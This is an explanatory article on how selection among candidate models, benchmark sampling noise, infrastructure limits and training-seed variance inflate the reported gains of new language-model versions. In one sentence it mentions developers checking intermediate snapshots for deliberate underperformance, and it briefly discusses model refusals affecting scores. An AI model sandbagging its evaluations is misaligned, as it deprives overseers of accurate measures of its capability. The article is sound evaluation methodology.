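# How release decisions inflate the apparent gains of new model versions

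## How a new model version is chosen and its gain reported

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release them as a series of versions. With each new version, they normally publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, next to the previous version's scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, describes the model as an upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with gains in agentic performance, meaning how well a model does work that takes many steps and uses tools. Some of such a gain may come from how the developer chooses which model to release, although customers and researchers read it as progress.

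Suppose a developer is choosing its next version from ten finished models, all exactly as good as the current version. Each would answer 70 percent of an unlimited supply of questions correctly. The developer gives each model a 500-question test. A model of this quality gets 350 right on average, but chance typically moves the count by about ten questions either way. The best of the ten will get about 366, or 73 percent. The developer releases that one and announces a gain of three points over the old version, which scored its expected 70 percent. The real gain is zero, even though nobody cheated or marked a test wrongly.

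The effect is three points only if the ten models' luck is independent. Models from one developer tend to be trained in similar ways and fail on the same questions, which narrows the spread between their scores and shrinks the effect. Differences in quality shrink it too, because the top scorer then wins more often on merit. But developers compete over margins much smaller than three points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-engineering tasks, the top score rose 13 times in 2025. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) puts the median rise at 0.8 points, or four tasks.

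### Terms

A developer chooses a new version from a group of *candidates*, which may be models, checkpoints or configurations, based on their scores on a set of questions called the *selection set*. A *held-out set* contains questions of the same kind that were not used to make the choice. A model's *true performance* is the average it would score over unlimited questions of that kind and unlimited repeated answers, since the same model often answers the same question differently on a second try. Nobody can observe true performance directly, but a score on a held-out set estimates it without bias toward the chosen candidate.

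The *winner's curse* is the tendency of the best of several noisy scores to exceed the winner's true performance. Xu and colleagues explain that each score on its own is unbiased, and that selecting the highest one introduces the bias. An error bar on the winning score therefore does not reveal this bias. Picking the top scorer can still be sensible, but it is a mistake to treat its winning score as a fair estimate of its performance.

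Two further quantities come from Hu and Tang (2026). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* studies AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. *Score inflation* is a model's score on the selection set minus its true performance, which in practice is measured by its held-out score. The *overstatement of the gain* is the reported gain between two versions minus the real gain, which equals the new version's inflation minus the old one's.

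The announced gain is the new version's score minus the old version's, so it depends on how inflated both scores are. In the example above, the old version's score was not inflated, so the announced gain was three points too high. If the old version had also been the luckiest of ten on a similar test, its score would have been about three points too high as well, and the two errors would have cancelled on average. A developer that always chooses in the same way can therefore publish scores that are all too high and gains that are about right. The errors no longer cancel when the new version has come through more rounds of choosing than the old one, or when the developer compares them on a benchmark that helped to choose only the new one.

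### The choices before a release

Choosing among ten finished models is a simplification, because developers make choices at many points during development. Much of the best public record of these choices comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its data, code and intermediate models along with the finished ones.

An early choice is the data mixture, the proportions of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources in the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained many very small models, each on a different mixture, with about five models for every data source. The researchers measured how well each small model predicted the correct answers to benchmark tasks, fitted an equation for each task that predicts this result from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. *Tülu 3*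 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Ai2 project, in which the researchers built a separate mixture for each skill, kept the ones that scored best, combined them, and went on adding and removing datasets where scores lagged. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 also got their mixtures through extensive trials on benchmarks, according to *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025).

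Only some of the luck at this stage carries over to the released model. The large model doesn't benefit when a small model trains unusually well by chance, but a blend that happens to suit the benchmark's particular questions may also raise the large model's score on those questions.

Lambert and colleagues repeated their supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, with different random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training. The five runs of the smaller model had benchmark averages between 59.8 and 60.1, and the three runs of the larger one averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. The team kept the best run at each size. It then reported the same averages used to choose those runs, 60.1 and 72.6, when it compared the models with its own previous generation and, at the smaller size, with two models from other developers. The chosen run scored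 0.2 points above the mean of all the runs at the smaller size and 1.1 points above it at the larger. Some of that difference may be real, because a different seed produces a different model, but one round of scores is not enough to tell a better model from a lucky test result.

Developers also vary settings on purpose, especially the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the preceding generation, average scores across a range of learning rates and schedule lengths differed by less than two points, and most were within half a point of each other. When candidates are that close, chance determines much of their ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel at the fine-tuning stage. They picked the best candidates by benchmark score and then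 put a set of informal "vibe-test" questions to each. Their final model at this stage was a merge, a weighted average of the internal parameters of two candidates. The vibe test adds evidence from outside the benchmarks used for selection, but its statistical uncertainty cannot be measured.

The developer can also choose among checkpoints, which are saved states of the model from a single training run. In the reinforcement-learning stage of Tülu 3, the model earns rewards for answers that a program can verify. Lambert and colleagues scored the smaller model every 100 steps during this stage and released the checkpoint with the best combined result on a mathematics test and an instruction-following test. At every model size, they chose a checkpoint from before the end of the run. Some runs of the smaller model reached 89.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87.6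 for the released model, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. Choosing a checkpoint by its average score limits the effect of luck on any single test.

Other developers describe much the same procedure. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), the team behind this Japanese model saved a checkpoint every quarter of a billion tokens (word fragments), scored them all on a lookup task in long texts and on Japanese writing, and chose the one with the best balance of the two. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent checkpoints over three different windows, which takes so little compute that the team could score all three averages each time and select the best. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) provides a counterexample. That team scored 22 merged checkpoints with the same tests it had used to choose its checkpoint, found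 trade-offs, and kept its original choice.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run, across 75 fine-tuning runs. It also warns that, with limited validation data, the checkpoint that looks best may be ahead partly because of sampling error. Each run's gap is the difference between its highest and lowest noisy scores, so the real differences are probably smaller.

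A finished model still has no single score. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model has an effort parameter with four settings, and a developer can combine each setting with different tools and surrounding software. An entry on SWE-bench is a model together with that software. A developer that tries eight combinations and publishes the highest score has selected among eight candidates, even though it trained only one model.

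Ettinger and colleagues removed most of this freedom by giving every model in their comparison the same length limit and sampling settings. They concede that some competitors would probably do better with a higher length limit. Lambert and colleagues chose their prompt for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because it raised scores, but it raised them across the models they tried, so it is less likely to have favored their own models by luck. They also compared five templates for formatting a conversation, whose average scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0, and rejected the highest-scoring one because it would have caused inconsistencies later in training.

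Then the developer decides which benchmarks to publish. If a version gains on eleven tests and loses on nine by chance alone, a table of the eleven looks like steady progress. There are good reasons to leave tests out. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept swinging between always giving one answer and always giving the other. Discarding a noisy test reduces the winner's curse if the developer does it before seeing the new version's score, but may add to it if done afterwards.

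The last choice is whether to release a new version at all, which can involve selection even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang show that if the developer releases the candidate only when it outscores the current version, its measured gain is unbiased before this filter but biased upward after it, because unlucky results never lead to a release. The bias is worse when most candidates are actually worse than the current version.

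Not every gain is suspect. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. Ettinger and colleagues reported that the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. That gain is far larger than lucky selection could plausibly produce. They also reported that the score on AlpacaEval, which compares chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

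### What developers disclose

Few developers record their choices in this detail. Lambert and colleagues observe that most successful models come with limited information about the data, code and recipes behind their later training stages. Developers even less often disclose what a reader needs to judge a gain: how many candidates competed, what the rejected ones scored, which effort settings they tried, which benchmarks they ran but left out, and which versions they decided not to ship. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented that some developers could test variants privately on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and withhold the scores.

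Closed developers test intermediate versions. In the second part of the Opus 4.6 review, thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying it evaluated two partially trained snapshots as well as the final model. However, the passage is about checking for deliberate underperformance and does not describe choosing between snapshots.

As a safeguard, Lambert and colleagues at Ai2 divided their benchmarks into a development group, which guided their decisions, and an unseen group, whose scores they did not look at while developing the models. Mathematics, for instance, had two development tests and one unseen test, but safety had no unseen test. For Ai2's Olmo 3 base models, Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks that they did not run before release.

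Setting aside unseen benchmarks is better than most practice, but it does not measure score inflation. That would require fresh questions of the same kind, and the unseen benchmarks are different and often harder tests. If a model scores 63 on the tests used to choose it and 50 on the unseen ones, the 13-point gap is almost no evidence of how much luck raised the first score. An unseen benchmark can still show whether a gain carries over to a related task. A benchmark is also held out only from particular decisions. Ai2 set aside BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, as one of four unseen benchmarks for its base models, but also included it in the suite it used to choose among later checkpoints.

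### Other reasons a score can mislead

Leakage occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data. Lambert and colleagues, for example, removed 11.3 percent of one mathematics dataset because it overlapped with a benchmark. The winner's curse can occur without leakage, and Xu and colleagues point out that it persists on private benchmarks.

Developers can also train a model for a test's format without including any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models that used the same amount of computing. The difference disappeared once every model had the same training on that type of task.

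A test has poor validity when it measures something other than what its readers care about. Singh and colleagues argue that academic multiple-choice tests have this problem because they do not reflect the open-ended ways people now use these models.

Fresh questions of the same kind help to tell these faults apart. The score stays high on them if the model practiced the format or the test is invalid, but inflation from leakage or selection disappears. Telling those two apart requires looking at the losing candidates. Leaked questions raise the score of every candidate that trained on them, whereas selection leaves the winner's score too high and the losers' scores, on average, slightly too low.

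## How much a benchmark score varies between measurements

Selection can inflate a score only to the extent that the score depends on luck. Researchers can measure the effect of luck by retesting the same model with new questions, with new attempts at the same questions, or on different hardware.

Suppose that a model has a probability p of answering a randomly drawn question correctly, and that each answer scores 1 or 0. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and a wrong one lies p below it. Weighting the squares of those distances by how often they occur gives p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is the variance of a single answer. Variances of independent answers add, so the total over N questions has a variance of Np(1 − p). Turning the total into a pass rate means dividing it by N, which divides the variance by N² and leaves p(1 − p)/N. The square root of that,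 √(p(1 − p)/N), is the standard error of the pass rate. In percentage points, it comes to:

| Number of questions | Score of 50% | Score of 70% | Score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 164 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

HumanEval, an older set of programming problems, has 164 questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500. A score falls within one standard error of true performance about two-thirds of the time, and within 1.96 standard errors 95 percent of the time. A score of 70 percent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is consistent with true performance anywhere from about 66 to 74 percent. Halving the standard error requires four times as many questions.

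The formula is old, but developers of language models rarely reported standard errors with their scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged them to do so and to treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from an unlimited supply. He also warned that the formula understates the error when questions come in related groups. MGSM, for instance, has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in German will probably fail it in French too, so the 2,500 questions provide less information than 2,500 unrelated ones would. In Miller's tests on Anthropic models, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.9 to 1.6 points. It tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text.

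### Question noise and answer noise

The formula combines question noise, which comes from the selection of test questions, with answer noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. If one model always solves half of all possible questions and always fails the rest, while another has an even chance on every question, both have a true performance of 50 percent. If each takes a fresh 500-question test once, both scores have a standard error of 2.2 points. The first model's error is entirely question noise, since its score depends only on how many of the questions it can solve are in the test, while the second model's error is entirely answer noise, since its chance of success is the same whichever questions are chosen.

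Real models fall somewhere in between. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance as follows:

total variance = variance of the model's success rate from question to question + average variance of its answers to the same question

The first term is question noise, which Wang calls data noise, and the second is answer noise, which Wang calls prediction noise. Both measure variation for a fixed trained model. Retraining the model with another seed would add variation.

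Miller considers a case where the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question term is then 1/12 and the answer term is 1/6. They add up to 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) for a score of 50 percent. Asking every question K times and averaging the results divides the answer term by K but does not change the question term. On 500 questions, the standard error falls from 2.2 points with one attempt to 1.6 with four, and more attempts cannot reduce it below 1.3.

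Answer noise can be large for agents, which take many steps and can go wrong at any of them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on SWE-bench Verified with two sets of agent software and at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). They repeated each combination ten times. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

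The runs differed even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely token and so produce the same output every time. Inference software splits and groups its calculations differently from one moment to the next, which changes the rounding and occasionally which token ranks highest. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, after which the agent could pursue a different solution. Another drawback of lowering the temperature, according to Miller, is that it can convert answer noise into question noise. On true-or-false questions, his model with evenly spread success rates would become one that is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, which would triple the question term of the variance to 1/4.

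The variation between runs is concentrated in some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one model on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and got mixed results on the other 16. On a single expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third.

Repeated runs measure only answer noise, because the questions stay the same. Wang gives the example of two models that take a test of 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. The gap will be exactly two points however often they retake the test, but on another 100 questions each score would typically move by about five points.

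Repeated runs can miss much of the uncertainty in a score, as the results from Bjarnason and colleagues show. With one of the two sets of software, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5 percent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points for one run at that score. Subtracting the variance between runs from the total variance leaves a standard error of about 1.9 points from question noise, which more runs would not reduce.

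The same problem affects advice on how many runs to do. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a one-point gain about 36. Those numbers match a calculation that counts only run-to-run variation, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. They are fine for a developer who cares only about those 500 tasks, but anyone who wants to know whether a new version is better at fixing software in general also has to allow for question noise.

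### Comparing two versions on the same questions

If the errors in two versions' scores are independent, the variance of the announced gain is the sum of the two scores' variances. Two scores of about 70 percent, each measured on its own set of 500 questions, have standard errors of 2.0 points each, and the difference between them has a standard error of 2.9 points.

Developers usually give both versions the same questions, though, and the versions tend to struggle with the same ones. An easy set of questions then raises both scores and does little to the difference. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the versions question by question. Suppose that the old version gets 350 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 365, a gain of three points. Many different patterns of answers could produce those totals, including these two:

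| | Versions that mostly agree | Versions that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 330 | 280 |
| Only the new version right | 35 | 85 |
| Only the old version right | 20 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 115 | 65 |
| Gain, in points | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard error of the gain | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The difference between the two versions' scores depends only on the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these disagreements would be a coin toss. With 55 disagreements, one version would typically lead by about √55, or 7.4, so the new version's lead of 15 is twice what chance would normally produce. With 155 disagreements, the typical lead is 12.4, and chance alone would produce a lead of 15 or more about one time in four. The published scores are 70 and 73 in both cases, so a reader needs the question-by-question results to tell the cases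 apart.

The noise that remains after pairing is also what matters when a developer chooses among candidates, because an easy selection set raises all their scores without favoring any of them.

To find out how much pairing helps in practice, Wang gathered question-level results on many benchmarks and compared every model with every other, more than 100,000 pairs. The SWE-bench Verified data came from the public leaderboard and had one answer per question. For MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model had answered every question about 1,000 times, which was enough to separate the two kinds of noise precisely.

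On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N), so the table at the start of this section also gives rough errors for gains. For two versions scoring around 70 percent on 500 questions, the standard error of the gain is about 2.0 points, compared with 2.9 if the two scores were independent. Xu and colleagues calculated a median rise of 0.8 points in the top score on SWE-bench Verified for 2025, which is less than half of one standard error.

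Wang explains the rule with a simple statistical model in which a language model nearly always solves some questions, nearly always fails others, and is unreliable on relatively few. (Formally, the success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p.) Question noise and answer noise then each make up half of a score's variance. If the same questions are hard for two language models, the question noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The answer noise from both remains, so the variance of the difference is two halves, which equals the variance of one score.

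In the real data the cancellation was incomplete, but answer noise usually still exceeded question noise after pairing. On MATH500, the part of the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the part due to answers. This means that a developer can gain a lot of precision by averaging several answers to each question. Wang's figures for HumanEval, for two models that score about 50 percent, show the effect:

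| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. When two versions are similar enough for most of the question noise to cancel, variation between runs accounts for most of the error in the difference between their scores. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With pairing and one answer per question, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

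The rule has exceptions. When models do little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, their errors are closer to independent and pairing helps less. At low temperatures, question noise can be the larger part of the total noise. Wang looked only at tests scored for correctness and did not correct for grouped questions, so the rule may understate the error on a benchmark like DROP.

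Averaging can also make a difference look more important than it is, because with enough answers even a tiny real difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models that answer each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly 60 and 61 percent of the time, respectively. Enough repetitions would show that the second model is better, but a user who took the majority vote of many answers would get every question right with either model.

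### Hardware, time limits and grading

All of this assumes that testing conditions stay the same, which is hard to ensure for agents. An agent installs software and runs programs, so it can fail a task because the machine ran out of memory. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Segato (2026) tested this at Anthropic by varying the hardware limits while keeping the model and agent software the same. The test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Under the strictest limits, the system shut down any task that exceeded its allotted memory, and the infrastructure error rate was 5.8 percent. With no limits, the rate fell to 0.5 percent and the score was six points higher. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, allowing five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

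Scores also depend on time limits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the limits on memory and time raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that kept running out of time. A slow connection to the model uses up the same time allowance. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) that more than half of failed attempts on a repaired version of the benchmark were timeouts. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, than with Terminal-Bench's baseline agent. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so it was mainly due to speed.

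Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. For example, some tests rejected valid solutions, and some tasks depended on outside software that had since changed. Fixing the faults changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points, but none of the 19 agents moved more than three places in the ranking.

Grading can have even larger effects. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a benchmark in which an AI model grades research reports, using a different judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Prompts probably matter less in some settings, since average scores with Ai2's five conversation templates were within 1.4 points of each other.

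Refusals, and how testers handle them, also affect a benchmark score. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes tests in which other Claude models stepped in when Fable 5.1 refused a task. Counting those tasks as failures lowers the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 85.0 to 79.0. Anthropic also offers the same trained model with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1, which scored 60.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 55.8 for Fable 5.1.

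Most of these effects are systematic, so adding runs or questions will not average them out. They largely cancel when a developer tests both versions in the same setup, though a tight time limit still favors a faster version. If the two scores come from different setups, the effects remain. Anthropic generally takes competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, so its comparisons with them are more exposed to this problem than comparisons between its own versions. Segato advises skepticism about leads of less than three points unless the setups are documented and match.

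The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since tried to remove the cause of the problem. In version 4.0 they gave every task an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach, and recalibrated the memory and processor limits. They also now raise the main version number whenever a change to the tasks or resources requires rerunning the models.

### Error bars in announcements from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 gives error bars for some benchmarks. Even apart from the bias that selection adds, some of the gains it reports are more certain than others.

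The clearest gain is on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific tasks, where the score rose from 24.7 for Fable 5 to 52.6. Anthropic reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points and explains that most of this uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, because models tend to solve a given task either nearly always or hardly ever. The gain of 27.9 points is more than four times its standard error, even without pairing the two models' results task by task.

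On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, the score rose from 42.0 to 55.8. Anthropic gives standard errors of only 1.6 to 2 points. It seems to have calculated them by treating every attempt as a separate question, since Fable 5.1 made 990 attempts and √(0.558 × 0.442/990) comes to 1.6 points. Miller had warned against this, because 15 attempts at one task are not independent. The figure would be right only if the model had the same chance of success on every task, but the benchmark's maintainers describe a wide spread of difficulty. If half of the variance comes from the questions, as in Wang's model, the standard error is about 4.5 points for each score and 6.3 for an unpaired difference. The gain of 13.8 points is still a little over twice that, so it is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the published errors imply. Fable 5.1's lead of 3.5 points over Claude Opus 5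 could be due to chance even if Anthropic's standard errors are correct.

Other gains are reported without error bars. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems, the average score over five attempts rose from 86.6 to 89.1. Under Wang's model, this 2.5-point gain is about three standard errors if the question noise cancels completely, but only 1.2 if none of it does. The question-by-question results would show how much of it cancels.

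On SWE-bench Pro the score rose from 80 to 81.2. Even if all the question noise cancelled, a 1.2-point gain would reach two standard errors only with nearly 900 problems and five attempts at each. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so the benchmark is a poor basis for claims about one-point gains.

Benchmark makers publish their own results when a new version comes out. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores of 65.5 percent (± 6.2) for Claude Fable 5 and 45.3 percent (± 6.3) for Claude Opus 4.8. The lead is more than twice the standard error of the difference even if those margins are single standard errors, and more than four times if they are 95 percent intervals. Opus 4.8 gained 4.0 points over Opus 4.7 on the same test, less than the margin on either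 score.

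## How much training randomness changes a score

Miller and Wang's standard errors leave out seed variance, the variation in scores between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. Developers can also select for this kind of luck when they choose which model to release. Unlike luck in the choice of questions, some of this luck produces a model that really is better.

### What a seed controls

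Training software takes its random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, these numbers set the model's starting weights (its internal parameters) and the order in which it reads the training documents. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model, so the seed mainly changes the order of the examples. In reinforcement learning, chance also affects the answers the model generates and learns from. A model that happens to find a good method early may keep using it for the rest of the run.

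Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most, a dispute Jordan (2023) reviews in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues reported that the order of the data had more effect than the starting weights, while Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the starting weights made a difference and fixing the order did not. A third group changed a single bit in the starting weights and got models that disagreed with each other as much as models trained from different seeds. This suggests that training can amplify almost any small difference, in which case its source matters little. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found something similar in language models. They averaged the predictions of several models, which helps only if the models make different mistakes, and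 got most of the benefit by varying only the data order or only the starting weights.

Some training runs are less sensitive. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to help a language model choose between answers found in retrieved documents. Three runs with the training questions in different orders had average scores of 53.4, 52.8 and 53.9, a standard deviation of 0.54 points. A rerun with the same data in the same order differed from the original by 0.1 points, though one rerun is weak evidence.

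### How a seed study works

In a seed study, researchers train several models with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and give each model the same test. The standard deviation of the scores shows how far a single run typically lands from the recipe's average. If a new recipe scores higher in one run, that is little evidence that it is better unless the gain is large compared with this standard deviation.

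Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, but its accuracy would not improve. They spent several weeks treating this as a data problem and built five more training sets. Then they trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions.

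They put the training variation at about twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points for their 1,000 questions. That ratio seems to be based on the full range of the three scores. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95 percent confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two of the scores are nearly identical and the third is far lower, which doesn't look like ordinary scatter. The low-scoring model left out the requested final answer line on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. The experiment shows convincingly that a single run can mislead, but it provides little evidence of how much runs usually vary.

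Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculated how many seeds a reliable comparison would take. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between two recipes, the number of runs needed for each recipe is about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 1.28 gives a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. With σ at 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take 40, both more than they could run. If σ were 0.5 points, six runs per recipe would be enough to detect a one-point difference.

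Seed variance also affects safety tests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two sets of harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each model fulfilled. After four passes through one of the datasets, a one-billion-parameter Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that difference may be answer noise, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, but such noise alone would typically spread five scores over less than 0.05. Fraser and colleagues chose this as their most extreme case. Their main conclusion, that fine-tuning makes the models substantially more harmful, held for every seed.

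The word "seed" can also refer to the randomness in a model's answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each with different seeds. They did no training, so the variation they measured came from the models' answers. Two of their mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, but the upper figures are probably ranges, because the standard deviation of a single run on 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points. One run on such a test isn't enough to tell similar models apart, and they recommend averaging at least ten.

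### How much the spread varies

Several papers from 2026 report seed studies alongside their main results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* covers reinforcement learning on programming problems, and *SD-Search* covers reinforcement learning for models that look up information before answering. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* covers fine-tuning on Nepali written in the Latin alphabet. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, AI agents try to improve a small language model in several subjects at once. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on 21 billion tokens.

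| Source | Training | Seeds | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Pretraining, 3 billion parameters | 3 | 0.25 (average of ten tasks) |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 3 | Below 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* | Fine-tuning, 2–8 billion | 3 | 0.6–1.0 (text-overlap score) |
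| *SD-Search* | Mostly reinforcement learning, 3 billion | 5 | 0.6–1.0 on large tests, 2.2–2.8 on a small one |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Training directed by AI agents, 4 billion | 3 | Mostly 1–3, at most 6.9 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning, about 35 billion | 3 | 4.4 |

One reason for the differences is the number of questions. The large tests in *SD-Search* have more than 3,000 questions each, and the small one has 125. If a new seed more or less randomly changes which questions a model answers correctly, the gains and losses cancel out more fully on a longer test, so the score changes less.

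Averaging over tasks also reduces the effect of training randomness. The three models from Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten tasks, but scored 32.0, 33.4 and 34.0 on one of them, a set of elementary science questions. On a separate grammar test, they scored 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3 overall, but their scores on questions about words such as "every" and "some" ranged from 72.4 to 79.3. When a developer announces a gain on one benchmark, that figure is therefore much noisier than a gain in a broad average.

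Neither remedy helps much when a seed changes a general tendency of the model, because many answers then change together. In the Greek experiments, a new seed cut one model's accuracy on true statements from 84.7 to 17.3 percent. The model had begun to answer "unknown" instead, and its results on the other kinds of statement did not change. Ai2 dropped BoolQ because of similar swings.

Larger models' scores often vary less, as the two rows for *Correctness vs Efficiency* show, but not always. The Greek model was the largest in the table and had the widest spread among the averages. When Ai2 repeatedly fine-tuned Tülu 3, the larger model's scores also varied more than the smaller one's.

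The stage of training is an even less reliable guide. *SD-Search* attributes one method's slightly steadier results to its use of supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but the standard deviations of the overall averages were 0.7 and 0.8 points, too close to distinguish with five seeds. Supervised fine-tuning also produced the failed Greek run. The length of training may matter more. Jordan trained image classifiers for 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data and found standard deviations of 0.56, 0.19 and 0.15 points.

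### Noise within a single run

A model's score also goes up and down during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared this checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise with the effects of the seed. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten that differed in their starting weights and ten that differed in the order of their data, and tested the intermediate checkpoints. To isolate each seed effect, they averaged each model's scores over its last checkpoints, which smooths out the fluctuations within a run, and then measured how much the averages varied within each group of ten. They measured checkpoint noise as the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores within a single run.

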